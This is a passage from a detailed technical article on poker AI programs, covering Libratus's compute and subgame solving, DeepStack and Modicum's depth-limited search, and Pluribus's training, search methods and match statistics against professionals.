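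Solving subgames during play also let Libratus vary its own bets. At the start of the first subgame in each hand, it raised or lowered all its bet sizes by a random amount of up to 8 percent, so the professionals kept facing new sizes.

### Overnight repairs

In the first two rounds, Libratus usually rounded bets to the nearest size in its blueprint. The professionals spent their evenings looking for sizes that it handled badly. Each day, the third module ranked the professionals' first-round bet sizes by how often they occurred and how far they were from the nearest blueprint size. It then computed responses to about three of them over 24 hours, and added those that had converged well enough by morning to the blueprint.

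Libratus used the professionals' bets mainly to decide where its blueprint needed more detail, and the new responses were meant to work against anyone. Programs that learn from an opponent usually look for mistakes to exploit, but doing so makes them exploitable too. Jason Les, one of the four professionals, told PSC (the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, which ran Bridges) that when the team found weaknesses, "those exploits just disappeared." The professionals also began to bet more aggressively early in the hand, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. Sandholm thought they were trying to avoid the later rounds, where Libratus was strongest.

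### Match results

Before the match with the professionals, the strongest available opponent was Baby Tartanian8, Brown and Sandholm's own program, which had won the 2016 computer competition. They played several versions of Libratus against it:

| Version of Libratus | Result against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint without its rarest late-round actions | 18 ± 21 |
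| Nested solving, using only Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes | 59 ± 28 |
| Full nested solving | 63 ± 28 |

The blueprint alone was about as strong as Baby Tartanian8, the previous best program, so Libratus's advantage came from search during play. For comparison, Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the next two programs in the competition by only 12 and 24 mbb/g. The results in the last two rows are too close to tell apart, so these matches do not show how much Libratus gained from using its own bet sizes.

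The match against the professionals lasted 20 days and 120,000 hands. Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou all specialized in the two-player game. They shared $200,000 in prize money, most of it divided according to how well each did. Libratus won $1,766,250 in chips. That is $14.72 per hand, or 147 mbb with a big blind of $100. It also beat each of the four individually.

Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, which means luck alone would produce such a result about once in 5,000 matches. The calculation treats the hands as independent, although both sides changed their play from day to day. This hardly matters because the winning margin was twice the margin of error, which is about 74 mbb/g either way for a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand.

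### What the 15 million core hours include

The usual figure for Libratus's computing is about 15 million core hours, but some accounts give 25 million. Brown and Sandholm published a breakdown of the larger figure in 2017:

| Use | Core hours |
|---|---|
| Exploratory experiments and evaluation | about 13 million |
| Blueprint | about 6 million |
| Nested subgame solving | about 3 million |
| Overnight repairs | about 3 million |
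| Total | about 25 million |

*Bridges Supercomputer Used to Build AI Model for Beating Humans at Poker* (Feldman, 2017) reported the smaller figure on the second day of the match, citing Sandholm, as the computation used to build Libratus. PSC's later article *Life Isn’t Chess—Times Six* likewise describes it as the computing used over two months to develop the program's strategies. The figure therefore leaves out nearly all the computing done during the match. The blueprint took about 6 million core hours, so the other 9 million were probably experiments. That would leave about 4 million core hours of experiments and evaluation outside the smaller figure, though no source gives this breakdown.

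Communications of the ACM describes the 25 million core hours as computing done during play and at night, but the breakdown puts only about 6 million in those periods. Pluribus's 12,400 core hours cover only its blueprint, so the comparable figure is the 6 million core hours for Libratus's blueprint, not 15 million.

Even the 6 million core hours may overstate the computation used. Each node had 28 cores, but Libratus used only 14 of them for the blueprint. On 196 nodes, 6 million core hours would take 46 days if all 28 cores were counted, which fits within the two months PSC reports, but 91 days if only 14 were. The total therefore probably includes the idle cores, in which case the working cores used about 3 million core hours.

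Accounts of the hardware used during play also differ. PSC gives 50 nodes, and Carnegie Mellon University gives 1,400 cores. These figures describe the same hardware, since each node had two processors (CPUs) with 14 cores each, for a total of 100 CPUs and 1,400 cores. The 50 nodes served one game at a time. Across the whole competition, Libratus used about 600 of the 846 nodes on Bridges. Subtracting the 196 used for overnight repairs leaves about 400, enough for eight games at once, or two per professional.

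If all 3 million core hours of subgame solving went into the match, Libratus used 25 core hours per hand, or about a minute on 1,400 cores.

Claudico, which lost to professionals in 2015, took only 2 to 3 million core hours to build, so Libratus had several times more computing as well as better methods. Sandholm attributed the improvement to the methods. The results against Baby Tartanian8 support crediting the search, but they do not measure how much the overnight repairs contributed.

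### Why every search ran to the end of the hand

Libratus had to search each subgame through to the end of the hand, when someone folded or the players showed their cards, so searching from earlier in the hand took far more computation. Ignoring the players' own cards, the one shared card still to come at the start of the third round has 48 possibilities. At the start of the second round, the remaining two cards can be dealt in 49 × 48 = 2,352 ways. At the start of the hand, the full set of shared cards can be dealt in about 52 million ways. Each extra round also multiplies the number of betting sequences.

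The overnight repairs indicate how much computation a search in the early rounds would have required. Each repair was much like solving a subgame that started in the first round. Computing three repairs took 196 nodes about a day, or roughly 44,000 core hours per repair. At that rate, the 1,400 cores that Libratus used for a game would have needed about 31 hours to respond to one bet. A much coarser abstraction would have made the search faster, but probably no better than the blueprint, which already kept all hands separate in those rounds.

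As *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) explains, searching during play took too much computation in the first half of the game, so Libratus looked up its moves in a precomputed table. That table had to be detailed enough to beat professionals without search. It also had to supply good estimates for the later rounds, since the reliability of safe solving depends on the values it starts from. DeepStack, a rival program from the same period, did not need such a table because it stopped its early searches partway and used a neural network to estimate the rest.

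## How can a search stop early when cards are hidden?

A chess program looks a few moves ahead, estimates the value of each position where it stops, assuming both players play well from there, and picks the move that leads to the best value. This kind of search fails in poker because a position with hidden cards has no single value. Otherwise, it could have started from the first betting round and used far less computation than Libratus's searches.

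### Rock-paper-scissors with double stakes

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, by Brown, Sandholm and Brandon Amos, illustrates the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 2 points instead of 1 if either player picks scissors. The first player picks an action and keeps it hidden, and then the second player picks his. If he plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, her actions earn on average:

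- rock: 2s − p
- paper: r − 2s
- scissors: 2p − 2r

All three are zero when he plays rock 40 percent of the time, paper 40 percent and scissors 20 percent. The game is symmetric, so this is also her equilibrium strategy.

Suppose she searches one move ahead, as a chess program would, and looks up the equilibrium value of each outcome. Rock, paper and scissors are all worth zero, so every strategy looks equally good, including always playing rock. But if she always plays rock, he can switch to paper and win a point every round. The zeros are correct only while he plays 40/40/20.

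In *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kroer and Sandholm (2020) proved that knowing the equilibrium value of every position is not enough in general for a search that stops early, although in their experiments it often was. In poker, the value of a strong hand depends on what both players believe about each other's cards. A player with the second-best possible hand will win chips from the third-best if she knows she is ahead, but may fold if she thinks her opponent has the best hand.

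One remedy is to make the value of a stopping point depend on how likely each hidden possibility is. Let r, p and s now be her own probabilities. If he knows them and replies as well as he can, she earns

value = the smallest of p − 2s, 2s − r and 2r − 2p

where the three terms are her average winnings against rock, paper and scissors. Always playing rock is worth −1, and playing each action a third of the time is worth −1/3. Only 40/40/20 is worth zero, so a search that uses this formula finds the equilibrium.

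### DeepStack

DeepStack, a program from the University of Alberta, applies this idea to poker. It has no blueprint and instead uses continual re-solving. Before each action, it solves a new subgame starting from the current situation, acts on the result and discards the strategy.

Between searches, DeepStack keeps only two lists. One holds the probability of each hand it could have, given how it has played so far. The other holds the amount the opponent could expect to win with each possible hand, according to the latest search. Safe solving uses these amounts as its fixed payoffs, so DeepStack doesn't need information about how the opponent has been playing. It also never rounds an opponent's bet, because each search starts from the actual bet.

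In the first two betting rounds, *DeepStack* (2017) stops its search as soon as the next shared cards appear, and a neural network estimates what each hand is worth at that point. The first three shared cards can come in 22,100 combinations, so a separate network for the first round estimates each hand's average value over all of them. In the third round, *DeepStack* solves to the end of the hand but groups similar hands in the last round. In the last round, it solves everything that remains. Each search starts by considering only folding, calling, three bet sizes and going all-in, and considers fewer actions further ahead.

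The network's input is 2,001 numbers: the size of the pot and, for each player, the probability that their hand belongs to each of 1,000 groups. It has seven hidden layers of 500 units each and estimates the value of every group as a fraction of the pot. A final step adjusts these values so that one player's average winnings equal the other's average losses.

To train the networks, the developers generated situations with random cards, pots and beliefs, and solved each one with CFR. They worked backwards through the hand, first training the network for the start of the third round on 10 million solved situations. They then trained the network for the start of the second round on 1 million, using the third-round network at the stopping points in those solutions. According to Brown, Sandholm and Amos, this took over a million core hours in total, about a sixth of what Libratus's blueprint took.

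### How strong was DeepStack?

In late 2016, 33 professionals played a total of 44,852 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against DeepStack, and 11 of them finished the 3,000 hands the researchers asked each to play. DeepStack won by 492 mbb/g, more than three times Libratus's margin of 147.

Sandholm said Libratus had faced better players. According to Financial Advisor, a trade magazine, Michael Bowling of the Alberta team conceded this but questioned whether people play their best over nearly a month. In Scientific American's *Time to Fold, Humans*, Murray Campbell, a computer scientist who knew both programs, said it was unclear which was better, since Libratus had played more elite professionals and DeepStack had won by a larger margin.

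DeepStack's large margin suggests that many of its opponents played badly. The opponents lost about two-thirds as much as they would have by folding every hand, which loses 750 mbb/g. In *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020) studied the match records and found that many of the opponents played far from sound strategy.

DeepStack did much better than earlier programs against local best response, the simple opponent from Lisý and Bowling's tests. When local best response could only fold or call, it won at least 407 mbb/g from each competition program but lost 428 mbb/g to DeepStack. So DeepStack had fixed one serious weakness, though a perfect opponent might still have found others.

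Zarick and colleagues also rebuilt DeepStack and had it play 150,000 hands against Slumbot, which won the 2018 computer competition and plays from a precomputed table. The rebuilt program lost by 63 mbb/g, with a standard error of 40, so the loss could have been bad luck. The result still suggests that DeepStack was not far ahead of the best programs without search, despite its large win over people.

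Supremus, an improved version of DeepStack, beat Slumbot by 176 mbb/g with a standard error of 44. It adds a network for the last round, and its second-round network learned from 5 million situations instead of 1 million. DeepStack's second-round network had made errors about four times larger on new situations than on its training data, a sign that it had too few training examples. In Supremus the two errors were nearly equal. Supremus also considers more bet sizes and runs its search entirely on a graphics processor. On the same hardware, it reaches a given accuracy over 5,000 times faster than DeepStack.

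Doug Polk, a leading specialist in the two-player game, used Supremus to prepare for a match in which he won about 1.2 million dollars from Daniel Negreanu, according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021). DeepStack's poor result against Slumbot therefore came from how its developers implemented belief-based values, rather than from the approach itself.

### Letting the opponent choose

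Brown, Sandholm and Amos took another approach in their program Modicum. When the search reaches a stopping point, the opponent chooses among several strategies for the rest of the hand, called continuation strategies. Each stopping point therefore has several values, one for each choice. The searching player has to find a strategy that does well whichever continuation strategy the opponent picks.

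In the rock-paper-scissors game, his continuation strategies could be rock, paper and scissors. If she has picked rock, the three values for her are 0, −1 and 2. He doesn't know what she picked, so he has to make the same choice whether it was rock, paper or scissors. In poker, likewise, his choice can depend on his own cards but not on hers, since choosing separately for each of her hands would amount to seeing her cards.

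Modicum creates continuation strategies in two ways, both of which start from a blueprint. On the second betting round, it uses the opponent's blueprint strategy and three distorted versions of it, one that folds more often, one that calls more often and one that raises more often. To make the version that folds more, Modicum multiplies every folding probability by 10 and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the blueprint folds 10 percent of the time, calls 60 percent and raises 30 percent, the distorted version folds 53 percent of the time, calls 32 percent and raises 16 percent. If the blueprint were an exact equilibrium, the distorted version would do just as well as the original against a player who kept to the equilibrium, because a player at equilibrium mixes only between actions that earn the same on average.

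On the first betting round, the program builds the set one strategy at a time. It starts with the blueprint as the opponent's only choice and runs the search. It then finds the opponent's best reply, assuming that the other player follows the search's solution up to the stopping point and the blueprint after that. The program adds this reply to the set and searches again. Finding a best reply is much easier than finding an equilibrium, because only one player's strategy can change.

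In the rock-paper-scissors game, this procedure could go as follows:

| His choices | A strategy the search might return | His best reply, which joins the set |
|---|---|---|
| 40/40/20 | always rock | paper |
| 40/40/20, paper | always scissors | rock |
| 40/40/20, paper, rock | always paper | scissors |
| 40/40/20, paper, rock, scissors | 40/40/20 | none that gains anything |

Until the last step, the search returns strategies that appear to break even but lose 1 or 2 points per round to a reply missing from the set.

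Poker has far too many possible continuation strategies to list, but Brown, Sandholm and Amos got good results by giving the opponent ten or fewer. One reason this works is that the opponent chooses separately at each infoset where the search stops. With ten strategies and 100 such infosets, the opponent has 10¹⁰⁰ possible combinations.

A blueprint is only a rough equilibrium, so some generated replies will beat it by exploiting its mistakes. The searching player would then play too cautiously, to guard against losses she could avoid by playing well later. The program corrects for this by lowering the values of such a reply until the reply does no better against the blueprint than the opponent's own blueprint strategy does.

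### When the result is an equilibrium

Brown, Sandholm and Amos proved that a search of this kind finds part of an equilibrium strategy if three conditions hold:

- The searching player has followed an equilibrium strategy up to the start of the search.
- The values at the stopping points assume that she returns to that equilibrium strategy afterwards, and they cover every strategy the opponent could play without randomizing.
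- If the search starts partway through a hand, she knows how much each of the opponent's possible hands could earn against her equilibrium strategy.

With these values, the opponent can respond to her however he likes. She can't do better than her equilibrium strategy against such an opponent, so the search has to return that strategy or one that is equally safe.

However, a program that met these conditions would already have an equilibrium strategy for the rest of the hand. Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues (2019), in *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, point out that one typically can't find the later part of an equilibrium without finding the earlier part, which the search is meant to find. They conclude that the theorem can't guarantee how well a real program will play but is a useful guide to designing one.

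Modicum doesn't fully meet the conditions, because its blueprint only approximates an equilibrium and it considers few continuation strategies. Kovařík and colleagues note that these two errors could add up to a very exploitable strategy, but expect the errors to partly cancel out in practice. Modicum also used unsafe solving on the first two rounds, which has no guarantee either, so only experiments can show whether the method works.

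### Exploitability tests

Brown, Sandholm and Amos measured exploitability in a shortened version of no-limit hold'em that ends after the second betting round. One player opens with a bet of three-quarters of the pot, but the abstraction includes only half-pot and full-pot bets. The program must compute a response using a search that stops at the end of the first round.

With a single value at each stopping point, the search did worse than rounding the bet at random to one of the two known sizes. Exploitability fell as the program added values, and the search soon did much better than rounding. With 16 values, exploitability was close to the lower bound, which was the level it would have had if the abstraction had included the bet from the start.

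Searching to the end of the game would have given a slightly better response, but the subgame would have been about 10,000 times larger. The values for the whole first round fit in a 42-megabyte table.

### Modicum against earlier programs

For full two-player no-limit hold'em, Modicum computed a blueprint with MCCFR in 700 core hours, using 16 gigabytes of memory. A four-core laptop could do this in about a week. Including the computation of values for the stopping points, the total was under 1,000 core hours.

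During play, Modicum searches to the end of the current round in the first two rounds and to the end of the hand after that. It stores ten values for each stopping point in the first round in a 240-megabyte table. At the end of the second round, it estimates four values by playing out the rest of the hand a few times with each continuation strategy. On four cores, it averages 20 seconds per hand, about as long as a professional takes.

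Its opponents were Slumbot and Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 competition winner that Libratus had also played. Both play from precomputed tables, which took about 250,000 core hours for Slumbot and 2 million for Baby Tartanian8. The results are in mbb/g, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
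| Search with one value per stopping point | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several values | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

The full version beat both opponents, though only narrowly. Against Baby Tartanian8, Modicum gained 63 mbb/g over its blueprint, 47 from search with one value and 16 from the extra values. Against Slumbot, the extra values added 12 mbb/g, which is within the margin of error. Even the one-value version solved the last two rounds to the end of the hand, which probably produced much of the gain.

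The matches may understate the value of having several continuations. Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot play fixed strategies, so they can't adapt to exploit a weakness in the search as the opponent in the exploitability test can. Modicum also gave up an easy way to win chips by mostly avoiding bet sizes that its opponents would have had to round.

Modicum was probably weaker than Libratus, which had beaten Baby Tartanian8 by 63 ± 28 mbb/g. Brown, Sandholm and Amos did not test Modicum against people.

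### Comparing the two approaches

In a variant of Modicum, a small neural network estimates the values at the end of the second round. This makes it easier to compare with DeepStack:

| | DeepStack | Modicum with a network |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers the network receives | 2,001 | 34 |
| Values it returns | 1,000 for each player | 4 |
| Evaluations of each stopping point per search | hundreds | 1 |
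| Needs a blueprint | no | yes |

DeepStack has to re-evaluate its stopping points whenever the strategy in the search changes, because the players' beliefs change too. With the best methods for poker, this happens about 500 times per search. MCCFR may change the strategy millions of times, so it is impractical to use with belief-based values. In Modicum, the values at a stopping point don't depend on the strategy, so the network calculates them once, before the search begins.

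A belief-based network's large input is hard to avoid. Kovařík and colleagues proved that in some games, ruling out a single combination of hidden cards can change the value of any other combination that fits the same public information. A network whose input omits some possible hands may therefore give wrong values for the rest. The input grows with the number of hands a player might hold, so the approach is harder to use in games with more hidden information than poker.

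DeepStack also takes more computation to train, because its network has to learn what hands are worth when both players play an equilibrium, for any beliefs they might have. Modicum's network only has to learn how a few strategies perform against one blueprint. Brown, Sandholm and Amos estimate that computing an equilibrium takes about 1,000 times as much computation as computing a best response in large games, roughly the ratio between the two programs' core hours.

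Modicum played somewhat worse when it used its small network instead of playing hands out, losing to Baby Tartanian8 by 11 ± 10 mbb/g.

The main advantage of belief-based values is that they don't need a blueprint, so they suit programs that learn a game from scratch, such as the later ReBeL and Student of Games. They also don't require the exact betting history, since the same strategy applies after any two sequences of bets that lead to the same pot and the same beliefs. A belief-based network can also be made more accurate without slowing the search, whereas the computation in Modicum's search grows in proportion to the number of continuation strategies.

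Modicum used far less computation than DeepStack, but this doesn't show that its approach leads to stronger play. The two programs never played each other, and Supremus later beat Slumbot by 176 mbb/g using belief-based values, compared with Modicum's 11. Modicum's approach can also improve with more computation. *DecisionHoldem* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2022) combined a modified form of Modicum's search with a blueprint that took about 4,000 core hours. It beat Slumbot by more than 730 mbb/g over about 20,000 hands, almost as much as Slumbot would have lost by folding every hand.

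The two approaches are also closely related. In the rock-paper-scissors game, letting the opponent choose among rock, paper and scissors is the same as taking the smallest of the three terms in the belief-based formula. Kovařík and colleagues showed that, more generally, a set of continuation strategies defines a belief-based value that allows for only some of the opponent's replies.

Kubíček, Burch and Lisý (2023), in *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games*, used this connection to get belief-based values without solving any subgames during training. They replaced the blueprint with a neural network that had learned by self-play, and trained a second network to estimate how well altered versions of the first network's strategy would perform. Adding search improved play in Goofspiel and Battleships.

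Letting both players choose a continuation strategy makes the search more flexible, but each pair of choices needs its own value. With four strategies each, a stopping point needs 16 values, instead of 4 when only one player chooses. With six players, it would need 4⁶ = 4,096 values, too many to calculate in advance for every stopping point. Pluribus let every player choose, so it had to estimate values by sampling during play.

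## How did Pluribus beat professionals after eight days on one server?

Pluribus computed a blueprint strategy by playing against itself for eight days, then used depth-limited search to improve on it during play. In *Pluribus*, an online discussion of the program, gwern quotes Noam Brown as saying that search made up for so many of the blueprint's weaknesses that the blueprint didn't need to be amazing. Brown thought a strong six-player program would probably have been infeasible without search.

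### Computing the blueprint

Pluribus computed its blueprint with external sampling. It updated the six players' strategies in turn, each time drawing the cards and the other five players' actions at random.

The first iterations were almost random play, so Brown and Sandholm used linear weighting to make them fade. Every 10 minutes for the first 400 minutes, the program multiplied all its regrets and strategy totals by

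(T/10) / (T/10 + 1)

where T is the number of minutes since the start. The factor is 1/2 after 10 minutes, 2/3 after 20 and 40/41 after 400. The product of all 40 factors is 1/41, so regrets from the first 10 minutes ended up with 1/41 of the weight of regrets from after minute 400. Later discounts would have changed little, and Brown and Sandholm decided they weren't worth the time.

Pruning began after 200 minutes. From then on, the program skipped actions with a regret below −300 million in 95 percent of iterations and explored every action in the other 5 percent. It never skipped actions that ended the hand immediately, because evaluating them takes almost no computation, or actions on the last betting round, because pruning there can't make the card groups effectively finer. Regrets could not fall below −310 million, so a skipped action needed to gain only about 10 million to be explored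 regularly again. Pruning helps even more with six players than with two, because good players fold most hands early, so their strategies reach less of the game tree.

The abstraction allowed 664,845,654 betting sequences, but self-play reached only about 414 million of them. Outside the small first round, the program allocated memory for a sequence only when self-play first reached it. Brown and Sandholm report that this more than halved memory use, although the two counts alone account for a saving of only 38 percent.

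Pluribus also used less memory for averaging. With six players, CFR's average strategy is not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium, so Pluribus kept a running average only for the first betting round, starting after 800 minutes. For the later rounds, it saved its current strategy to disk every 200 minutes and averaged the saved copies. An eight-day run produces more than 50 of these copies. This approach nearly halved memory use and reduced the computation in each iteration.

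### What the 144 dollars cover

Pluribus's blueprint took 12,400 core hours to compute. That is less than two hours over eight days on 64 cores (64 × 8 × 24 = 12,288 core hours). The run needed less than 512 gigabytes of memory. Brown and Sandholm put its cost at about $144, or about 1.2 cents per core hour, at 2019 spot rates, the discounted rates that cloud companies charge for spare capacity.

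This price covers one training run and excludes earlier versions of the program. According to a press account that gwern quotes, professional player Darren Elias found weaknesses in one of them, including a tendency to bluff too often. The researchers then modified and retrained the program, using suggestions from Elias and other players. Brown and Sandholm don't give a total for all the development runs.

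Testing was harder than training. Brown said that training was very cheap, but luck made it very slow to find out whether one version was better than another. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) reports payments totaling $56,000 to the professionals in the two published experiments, almost 400 times the price of the training run.

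### When Pluribus searches and where it stops

From the second betting round on, Pluribus always searches. On the first, it searches only when an opponent's raise is too far from the blueprint's sizes to round. How far ahead it looks depends on the round and the number of players:

| Betting round | Players | Where the search stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | four or fewer left in the hand | start of round 2 |
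| 2 | three or more at the start of the round | start of round 3, or right after the second raise if that comes first |
| 2 | two at the start of the round | end of the hand |
| 3 and 4 | any number | end of the hand |

Pluribus therefore stops its search early only in the first half of a hand, when the remaining game is largest. Each search considers one to six raise sizes at each decision and 100 to 2,000 betting sequences in total.

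For each player, including itself, Pluribus tracks the probability of each of the 1,326 hands that player might hold, from the viewpoint of an observer who sees no private cards. It uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities as players bet. Suppose two hands are equally likely, and a player would raise 90 percent of the time with the first and 10 percent of the time with the second. If the player raises, the first hand becomes nine times as likely as the second.

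Pluribus then solves the subgame for every hand it might hold and plays the strategy for the hand it actually has. If an opponent bets an amount that the subgame left out, Pluribus adds it and solves the subgame again from the start of the betting round.

### Four ways to finish the hand

At each stopping point, every player still in the hand chooses one of four continuation strategies. As in Modicum, these are the blueprint and three versions of it, one that folds more often, one that calls more often and one that raises more often. Pluribus multiplies the favored probabilities by 5, while Modicum multiplies them by 10.

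The search treats this choice as one more action in the game, so CFR works out how often each player should pick each strategy.

In Modicum, only the opponent had this choice, which made the searching player too defensive. Brown and Sandholm found that giving Pluribus the same four options as its opponents worked better than Modicum's correction for this problem.

Pluribus needs these strategies in memory during play. To save space, it draws one action in advance for each decision point in each strategy and stores only that action. If there are four legal actions, this takes 2 bits, compared with 128 bits for four regrets of four bytes each. A fixed draw could bias the results if the search kept returning to the same decision point, but that rarely happens.

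### Why the search is unsafe

Pluribus uses unsafe search, which assumes that opponents have been playing the strategy Pluribus computed for their seats. This can make a program easier to exploit.

Brown and Sandholm chose this method because safe search tends to do worse in actual matches. Unsafe search is also about four times faster in six-player poker because it can ignore any hand that a player would already have folded, which is most hands.

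Pluribus reduces the danger by starting each search at the beginning of the betting round. A search from its latest decision would assume that opponents had followed its previous solution up to that point. Going back to the start of the round allows for opponents who have switched strategies since then. Brown and Sandholm add that unsafe search usually produces strategies with low exploitability when it starts just after new shared cards are dealt, although their own 2017 tests included a serious exception.

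Solving the same round twice can also cause a contradiction. Suppose actions A and B lead to equivalent situations. The first solution always picks A, so Pluribus plays A. The second solution always picks B, so it may contain no sensible plan for play after A. Pluribus therefore keeps the probabilities of the actions it has already taken with its actual hand fixed. Its strategy for other hands can still change, as can the opponents' strategies.

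Unlike standard CFR, Pluribus plays the strategy from the last iteration of a search instead of the average over all iterations, because the average still contains traces of bad actions from early iterations. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that playing the last iteration's strategy could make Pluribus more exploitable, but they think it is too unpredictable for an opponent to take advantage.

### A supercomputer node, not a laptop

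During play, Pluribus used 28 processor cores and less than 128 gigabytes of memory. It averaged 20 seconds per hand against copies of itself, about twice as fast as professionals usually play. At that rate, 10,000 hands would take about 1,600 core hours, an eighth of what the blueprint took.

People often describe Pluribus as having run on a laptop or a few commodity servers. In *A New A.I. Is Running the Table Against Poker Pros*, Kahn (2019) compared the training machine's 512 gigabytes of memory to that of a souped-up gaming laptop. Kahn also reported that training took 128,400 core hours, about ten times the true figure.

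Pluribus trained on one node of the Bridges supercomputer and played on another. The training node had four 16-core server processors and 3 terabytes of memory, about 100 times as much memory as a high-end laptop had, according to PSC's *Life Isn't Chess*. Pluribus needed only about a sixth of that memory, and the $144 estimate assumes that anyone could rent a suitable server. But PSC says the program used more computing power than commodity personal computers offered at the time.

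### The two experiments

In June 2019, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won at least $1 million playing poker. Every player started each hand with 100 big blinds. The professionals knew which player was the program, but knew one another only by aliases. They usually played several tables at once, with no time limit on decisions.

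The professionals shared $50,000. Each earned $1 per hand, plus or minus half a cent for every mbb/g they won or lost after a correction for luck, with a minimum of $0.40 and a maximum of $1.60 per hand. This gave them a reason to play well without risking their own money.

In the other experiment, Elias and Chris Ferguson, a former World Series of Poker champion, each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. The copies could not collude, because Pluribus receives no information about who its opponents are and doesn't adapt to them. To reduce the effect of luck, Brown and Sandholm replayed each hand with another copy in the human's seat and subtracted its result from the human's.

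After the scientific paper was finished, Linus Loeliger played 5,000 hands in the same format. Many consider him the best six-player no-limit player in the world, according to Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6 player poker* (2019). The table gives Pluribus's winnings in the first row and the human's losses in the others:

| Experiment | Hands | Result in Pluribus's favor (mbb/g) | Standard error | p-value |
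|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals, one Pluribus | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 | 0.028 |
| One professional, five copies | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 0.014 |
| – Elias | 5,000 | 40.2 | 21.9 | 0.033 |
| – Ferguson | 5,000 | 25.2 | 20.2 | 0.106 |
| Loeliger, five copies (later) | 5,000 | 5 | 10 | not reported |

Brown said in Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker* that 48 mbb/g is roughly what elite professionals aim to win from weaker players.

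Facebook AI gives a p-value of 0.021 for the first experiment instead of 0.028, probably because it counts 13 hands that the professionals played beyond the planned number. Brown and Sandholm left these hands out, but report that including them raises the win rate to 50.9 mbb/g, which gives a p-value of 0.021 with the same standard error. Pluribus must have won about 33 big blinds in those 13 hands, which shows how much a few hands can change the result even after a correction for luck.

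Pluribus often made "donk bets", which means calling at the end of one round and then opening the next with a bet. Most professionals consider this a mistake. But its play supported their view that players should rarely enter a hand by just calling the big blind. Pluribus tried this early in self-play and gradually stopped doing it.

### How much of the win depends on the correction for luck?

Kim and Sandholm calculate from the published hands that Pluribus's raw result against five professionals was −70 mbb/g, a loss of 700 big blinds over 10,000 hands. The standard error was 88 mbb/g, so the raw result is compatible with a true win rate of 48 mbb/g and also with a losing one.

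AIVAT moved the estimate by 118 mbb/g, an unusually large correction but not a suspicious one. As a rough check, if the luck that AIVAT removes is unrelated to the noise that remains, that luck should have a standard error of √(88² − 25²) = 84 mbb/g. The correction is 1.4 times that, and a player would be at least this unlucky in about one match out of 12.

Simpler corrections do not turn the loss into a win. Brown and Sandholm published each professional's win rate, corrected only for the luck of the private cards. Weighted by hands played, these rates average to a loss of about 73 mbb/g for Pluribus. Kim and Sandholm used methods that correct only for the luck of the cards and got estimates between −98 and −22, with standard errors of 75 to 99. The full version of AIVAT has a much smaller standard error because it also uses the probabilities of Pluribus's own actions.

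These probabilities are not public, so outsiders can't recalculate the figure of 48. Kim and Sandholm's support for the original result is not independent, because Sandholm is one of Pluribus's two designers. The main reason to trust the result is the proof that AIVAT is unbiased when researchers fix its estimates in advance. Without AIVAT, reaching the same precision would have taken about 124,000 hands, or five months of play at the same pace.

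### Was Pluribus superhuman?

Brown and Sandholm used one-tailed tests, which check only whether Pluribus was winning. Two-tailed tests, which also allow for the possibility that it was losing, would double the p-values to 0.056 and 0.028, so the first would no longer be below the usual threshold of 0.05. A one-tailed test is reasonable for their question, and the two experiments support each other. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine independent tests, gives a joint one-tailed p-value of about 0.003.

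A larger problem is that the tests measure Pluribus against its average opponent. If it wins 48 mbb/g at a table of six, its five opponents lose an average of just under 10 each, but the best of them may have won as much as Pluribus or more. AIVAT can't settle this because it can't correct for the professionals' own decisions. One professional finished 142 mbb/g ahead over 9,121 hands, with a standard error of 86.

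The match with Loeliger comes closest to a test against the best human player. He lost 5 mbb/g with a standard error of 10, so he may have been slightly better or slightly worse than Pluribus. Including him reduces the professionals' average loss against five copies of Pluribus from 33 mbb/g to 23, which is still statistically significant with a standard error of about 10.

Facebook AI calls a program "superhuman" if it beats human opponents, including elite professionals, in the long run. The experiments support this description of Pluribus against the professionals as a group, but they don't show that it was better than every human player.

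With six players, CFR isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium either. It still guarantees that average regret shrinks towards zero, and it eliminates actions that are always worse than some alternative, including those that become so once other bad actions are ruled out. But a strategy could meet both conditions and still lose to a table of professionals. Brown and Sandholm reply that no solution concept from game theory convincingly defines good play with more than two players.

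Without a guarantee, opponents might eventually find a weakness. Facebook AI argues that the professionals had ample time to look for one over several days and thousands of hands, and Brown said that Pluribus's results showed no sign of declining. Elias, who had criticized the earlier version, said of the later one that "you couldn't find any holes". But a commenter in the discussion that gwern started reports that another participant thought Pluribus was not that strong and definitely had holes. This report is secondhand and anonymous, and gwern replied that the professionals had not exploited any such holes. Still, 12 days is short compared with the years that players have to study a program they can practice against.

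Facebook AI also says that Pluribus taught itself to win with no examples or guidance on strategy. It learned without studying hands played by humans, but the eight-day run benefited from human judgment and earlier computation. Brown and Sandholm manually chose its bet sizes from those that earlier versions had tended to use, and the professionals' criticism led to changes in the program.

### Why the code is not public

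Brown and Sandholm published the hands from the match and pseudocode for the main algorithms, but not the program itself. They argue that the risks of releasing it outweigh the benefits because people play poker for money. Brown added that six-player no-limit is very popular, whereas hardly anyone still played two-player limit hold'em professionally.

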